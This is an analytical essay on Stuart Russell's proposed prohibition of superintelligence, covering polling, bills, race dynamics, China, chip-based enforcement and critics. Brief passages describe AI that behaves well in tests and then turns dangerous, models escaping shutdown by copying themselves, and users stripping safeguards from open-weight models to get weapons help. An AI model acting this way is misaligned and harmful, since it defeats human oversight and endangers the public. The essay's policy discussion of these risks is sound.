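Russell's argument for the second condition is that companies are gambling with everyone's lives without their consent. In his interview with Whitworth, he demanded to know what entitles people who want to speed AI up to risk human extinction "without asking us". This objection is much weaker once the first condition holds, because the risk would then be tiny, so scientific consensus might be enough if extinction were the only concern.

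He has another reason for asking the public, though he does not present it as a defence of the condition. He told Whitworth that even if a superintelligence were safe, and it cured diseases and ended drudgery, people might have no purpose. He keeps asking others to describe a good life alongside such machines, and nobody has been able to. Scientists have no special authority on whether people should want to live like that, so it makes sense to put the decision to everyone.

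The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside the statement to show that this support does not exist now. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" close to the statement's strict definition, then rated reasons for and against developing it.

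The launch publicity gave three figures from the poll, 64, 73 and 5 per cent, which do not all answer the same question. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) sets them out more carefully. The 73 per cent support "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, which is compatible with building superintelligence. The 64 and 5 per cent figures both concern how superhuman AI should be developed, and the full answers to that question were roughly as follows. The second, fourth and last rows are calculated by subtracting the published figures.

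| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Only after proof that it is safe and controllable | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Companies should develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| No classified answer | about 4% |

The 64 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. Hardin presents it as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of those people do not want superintelligence at all. Only about a third of adults chose the position closest to the first condition.

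Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further in the press release, claiming that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently reached this by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100. But the remainder includes people who would leave development to ordinary business, had mixed views or gave no clear answer. The institute also equates the status quo with development "as quickly as possible". Respondents could just as well have thought that "normal business processes" described it, in which case 16 per cent support the status quo. The poll does show that far more Americans oppose building superintelligence under present conditions than support it. An undated poll by Public First, a research company, is consistent with this. It found that 23 per cent of Americans called trying to create a superintelligence a good idea, and that 44 per cent had not known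 that leading AI laboratories were trying to.

The table also suggests what meeting the second condition would take. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, and everyone waiting for proof then accepted it, support would rise from 16 to about 50 per cent, or to 66 per cent with all the ambiguous respondents added. Whether either figure would count as "strong public buy-in" is unclear, because the statement sets no threshold. The statement also doesn't specify which public must agree, and an American majority could hardly consent for people in other countries, who are also aboard the aeroplane in Russell's analogy.

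### Objections to the wording

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive and silly. In the exchange that Mowshowitz collected, Ball argued that signing felt good only because the text left out how anyone would carry it out. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out a plan. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before demanding a ban. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

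Tegmark's comparison is an adequate defence of a petition but a weaker defence of a proposal like Russell's. Legislators eventually had to choose an age limit for child labour, and someone would likewise have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. Respondents to the institute's poll most often wanted international scientific organisations, along with national regulators, to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. But even a respected panel would need to know how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows.

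Ball also objected to the first condition itself. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the words about proving safety worried him because he could not see how existing research could go on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed that the authors added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

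Researchers could partly address this worry by studying weaker systems and working on designs like the assistance game. But Russell argues that a machine can behave well in every test and turn dangerous once it becomes capable enough to find new options. If so, experiments on weak systems cannot establish how a superintelligence would behave, and the prohibition rules out experiments on a strong one. Scientists would have to reach consensus largely through theory, about a kind of machine that nobody had built, which might be possible but is not how aircraft are usually certified.

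Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan does not expect even AGI soon. If that forecast is right, a prohibition limited to superintelligence would interfere with very little for years.

### The American and British bills

Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that legislators in two countries tried to turn the idea into law in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

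*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than the one in the statement's preamble, so the bill would apply much earlier, and a strict judge might find that it covers some existing models. The bill separately covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

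The summary gives no conditions for lifting the ban. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that the act would "permanently ban" superintelligence. Only a separate pause on other advanced AI would end, once the new agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Scientists would advise the agency, but the summary gives neither them nor the public a way to lift the ban. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. This is a ban in the usual sense, and it goes well beyond the proposal Russell defended.

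The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, defines the systems it targets by the danger they pose. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition covering systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities or make them ineffective. A developer that could show its system was unable to escape human control might argue that the law did not apply, however intelligent the system was. That would bring the British bill closer than the American one to Russell's idea of a safety requirement. But the campaign group ControlAI, which wrote the text, plainly wanted a lasting prohibition. The purpose stated in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence in the United Kingdom.

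Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Sanders and Casar face a Republican majority in Congress, and bills like Sobel's, which individual members introduce without government support, rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government declined to back Sobel's bill but was considering narrower measures against national security risks.

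## Why Russell says governments must impose it

Russell looks to governments because he thinks AI companies cannot stop on their own. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Fortune, he said that each head of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". Rivals would overtake a company that stopped, and its investors would quickly replace its head. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with the life of every person on earth.

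### The race between companies

According to Gardels, Russell said in his July podcast that the executives face a prisoner's dilemma. Each player in such a game does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table below illustrates this with two companies and invented numbers. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

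| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B stops, company A gets 6 by stopping and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by stopping. Promises to stop do not help, because each company gains by breaking its promise. But if a government fines a company 3 for racing, A gets only 5 from racing when B stops and −1 when B races, so stopping becomes the better choice whatever B does.

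Russell's own evidence doesn't quite fit a prisoner's dilemma. He said on the podcast that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew its rival would stop. A leader who would really stop once the others did must prefer a general halt to winning alone, perhaps because the winner could still lose control of the machine.

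Replacing each 8 in the table with a 5 gives what game theorists call an assurance game. A now prefers to stop if B stops and to race if B races, so no fine is necessary, but A has to trust B. With these numbers, A should stop only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to stop too. If A has five rivals, any one of which could ruin the halt, it has to be about 92 per cent sure that each will stop.

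In an assurance game, governments might only have to broker an agreement and inspect the companies, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also have to punish companies that cheat. Russell's remarks about investors suggest a prisoner's dilemma, since an executive may fear extinction, but shareholders who care mainly about returns would still want the payoff of 8. His conclusion holds in both games, because even executives who want to stop need someone to check on their rivals.

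### The Chernobyl conversation

Russell says that the head of a leading AI company told him governments would not regulate effectively until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. Russell told Whitworth in December 2025 that the executive had described an arms race that no company could leave and only government could end. The executive saw such a disaster as the best case, because without one governments would not regulate and a much bigger catastrophe would eventually follow.

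Russell suggested that this disaster might be a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications, a war started by manipulating people's opinions, or a small engineered pandemic. He thought each could lead to thousands or millions of deaths and cost several hundred billion to several trillion dollars.

Russell is the only source for the story, and nobody else can confirm it because he has not named the executive. He told it again in February and July 2026, and the versions agree, but that shows only that he is consistent. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he added that other chief executives privately say "I wish I could stop", although only Amodei had said so publicly. Several of them publicly backed a slowdown seven months later, which makes Russell more credible about what they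 say in private.

Even if the executive said exactly this, it is just one person's political forecast. It is also a convenient one, because someone who believes that only a disaster will bring regulation has an excuse to keep building until then.

### China

Russell's argument that a company cannot stop because its rivals would overtake it seems to apply to countries too. By the same reasoning, the United States cannot stop because China would overtake it. According to Roll Call, Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the American bill, acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

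Russell told Whitworth that it is false to claim China has no regulation, since Chinese developers must submit their systems to rigorous government testing. In America, he said, even systems that have convinced a child to commit suicide can stay in use. He had drawn a similar contrast in September 2023, when he said that the United States and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever", according to Fortune (2023). China's testing requirement is good evidence that its government is willing to restrain its companies. But a test before release does not stop a laboratory from developing superintelligence, which the statement would prohibit.

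His other reply is that everyone loses if AI systems become uncontrollable. In effect, this puts governments in an assurance game, because no country gains by being first to build a machine that nobody controls. This argument will persuade only governments that take the danger seriously. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as fake, according to InternetUA. The Chinese government does not support a slowdown and suspects the United States wants one to hold China back, as BFM.ru's *Насколько возможно всеобщее замедление ИИ-разработок?* (2026) reported.

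The objection is strong against a prohibition in one country but much weaker against a joint prohibition, which the statement allows. Trump also said America was leading China "by a lot". If so, America could slow down for a while and negotiate before it lost its lead.

### Lost benefits

A prohibition would also delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. Russell partly answers this objection by arguing that specialised systems, such as protein-folding models, bring many of the benefits without AGI. He told a German newspaper that progress comes from narrow models that draw on biology, physics and other fields, and that European research centres were capable of building them. The statement would not restrict today's general-purpose models either, so people would lose only the benefits that need a superintelligence.

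Those could still be enormous. A very generous assumption is that a safe superintelligence would end death. About 60 million people die each year, so each year's delay would then mean 60 million preventable deaths. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, or about 13 years' worth of deaths. On these assumptions, a delay of up to 13 years that removed the risk would save lives on average, but a delay of several decades would not. Smaller benefits would justify a longer wait, as would counting the future generations who would never live if humanity died out. The objection is therefore strongest for someone who expects very large benefits from superintelligence, thinks the risk is low and cares mainly about people alive now.

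### Chips that check software

Governments that agreed on a prohibition would still have to enforce it. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors would probably find it harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which they can count, because a data centre looks much the same whatever software it is running.

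Russell told Whitworth that he thought the most promising approach was to build AI chips that check whether software is safe to run, though he expected this to be difficult. He returned to the idea in November 2026, when he warned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could within a year become as great a security threat as giving weapons to billions of people. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises his reasoning that users can remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons, and that nobody can contain the software once it has spread. Russell suggested that manufacturers build chips with a security lock that users cannot remove. He also wanted a shutdown code for AI agents that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

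A chip could check software in at least two ways. The simpler is to refuse to run anything without a valid digital signature from an approved inspector. This would block an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody had removed, because any change to the model would invalidate its signature. It would also block a system that a company had trained in secret and never submitted for inspection. It would not block a dangerous model that the inspector had wrongly approved, or stop somebody from using an approved model to do harm.

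The more ambitious way is for the developer to supply a mathematical proof that the software is safe, and for the chip to verify the proof. The developer has to supply it because no general procedure can work out how every possible program will behave. This method would depend less on an inspector's judgement, but nobody can yet write such a proof for a modern AI model, or even define "safe" precisely enough to begin.

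Neither method would affect chips already in use or chips made by a country outside the agreement. This is a serious gap on Russell's timetable, because models that become dangerous within a year will run on chips people already own. Locks would be more useful against superintelligence if building it required a vast number of new chips, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

### Critics of restriction

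Some critics think such restrictions would do harm even if governments could enforce them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a rival species. They argue that allowing only a few developers to build powerful models would concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. They also argue that malicious developers would ignore the rules, and that governments would need increasingly harsh measures as training became cheaper.

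The point about concentration applies better to licensing than to the statement, which would let nobody build a superintelligence. But Russell's chips would give whoever approves the software great power over what other people can do with their computers. The point about rule-breakers is harder to answer. The largest training runs now need so much hardware and electricity that they are hard to hide, but that could change as costs fall, and a military laboratory could use official secrecy to hide one even now.

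Others object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a world where drone safety money goes to studying whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while experts on collisions with airliners get no funding. Grossman (2026) likewise writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems are multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin's interview with Robert Sparrow, describes the neglected danger as AI that already directs weapons with little human oversight.

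These critics are right that money and attention are limited. But Russell also spent years campaigning for a treaty against autonomous weapons, and he regularly cites chatbots that have harmed children. Greenwood's comparison assumes that superintelligence is about as likely as dogs with thumbs, although some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

### How the argument fared in 2026

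In 2026, AI executives publicly said much of what Russell had said they wanted. After the July statement by AI company employees, Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and InternetUA lists Hassabis, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters. Amodei also said that companies could not set common release standards without government involvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report of his television interview. Russell had already interpreted the executives' earlier remarks as "signaling to the government" that it must step in. JD Vance, the American vice-president, seems to have understood this, as TechRadar quotes him in the title *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

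Millar (2026) argues in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Altman's and Amodei's statements are full of contradictions. Russell's argument can explain some of these contradictions, because people in a prisoner's dilemma may keep doing what they say everyone should stop doing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not want to slow down. He advised running "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). But Russell was talking about companies that build the leading models, and Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to them.

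Russell exaggerated what the willing executives wanted. He said in July that Amodei and Hassabis "think we have to stop", but Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing did not mean an end to training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. The power to block training is close to the certification Russell wants, but the waiting period has the fault Russell found in the September plan, because it would end on schedule whether or not anyone had shown that the model was safe.

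Russell's claim that no company can act alone now needs qualifying. Anthropic paused some of its training in early September, as Fortune reported. Thickstun (2026), who considers the risk to humanity overstated, writes in *Not without danger* that OpenAI also paused work on its most advanced models that month and resumed it in October. Investors did not punish Amodei for his warnings. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that people who bought Anthropic's newly issued shares in November could not say that he hadn't warned them. Russell was therefore wrong that investors would not tolerate anyone with second thoughts. But a pause of a few weeks costs a company far less than a halt that lasts until scientists agree, which nobody has tried.

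Governments reacted to the Hugging Face break-in, though it was not a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September when a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact's aims, listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, but not a prohibition. The unnamed executive had predicted that *effective* regulation would need a disaster, and these declarations and proposals do not yet disprove that.

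Russell called the United States "the odd one out" in December 2025, and Trump's later statements supported that description. At the UN, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

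Russell gives good reasons why companies need a government to stop them, but the government with the most power over the leading companies does not want to. This is the weakest point in his case for government action. In September he was hopeful that public attention, the executives' support and forthcoming international talks had created a chance to change course. He added that humanity has a right to halt a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after companies have invested trillions in it. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests that other countries close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. That would pressure American companies without Washington's consent, but it could not stop one from developing a superintelligence at home for its own use.
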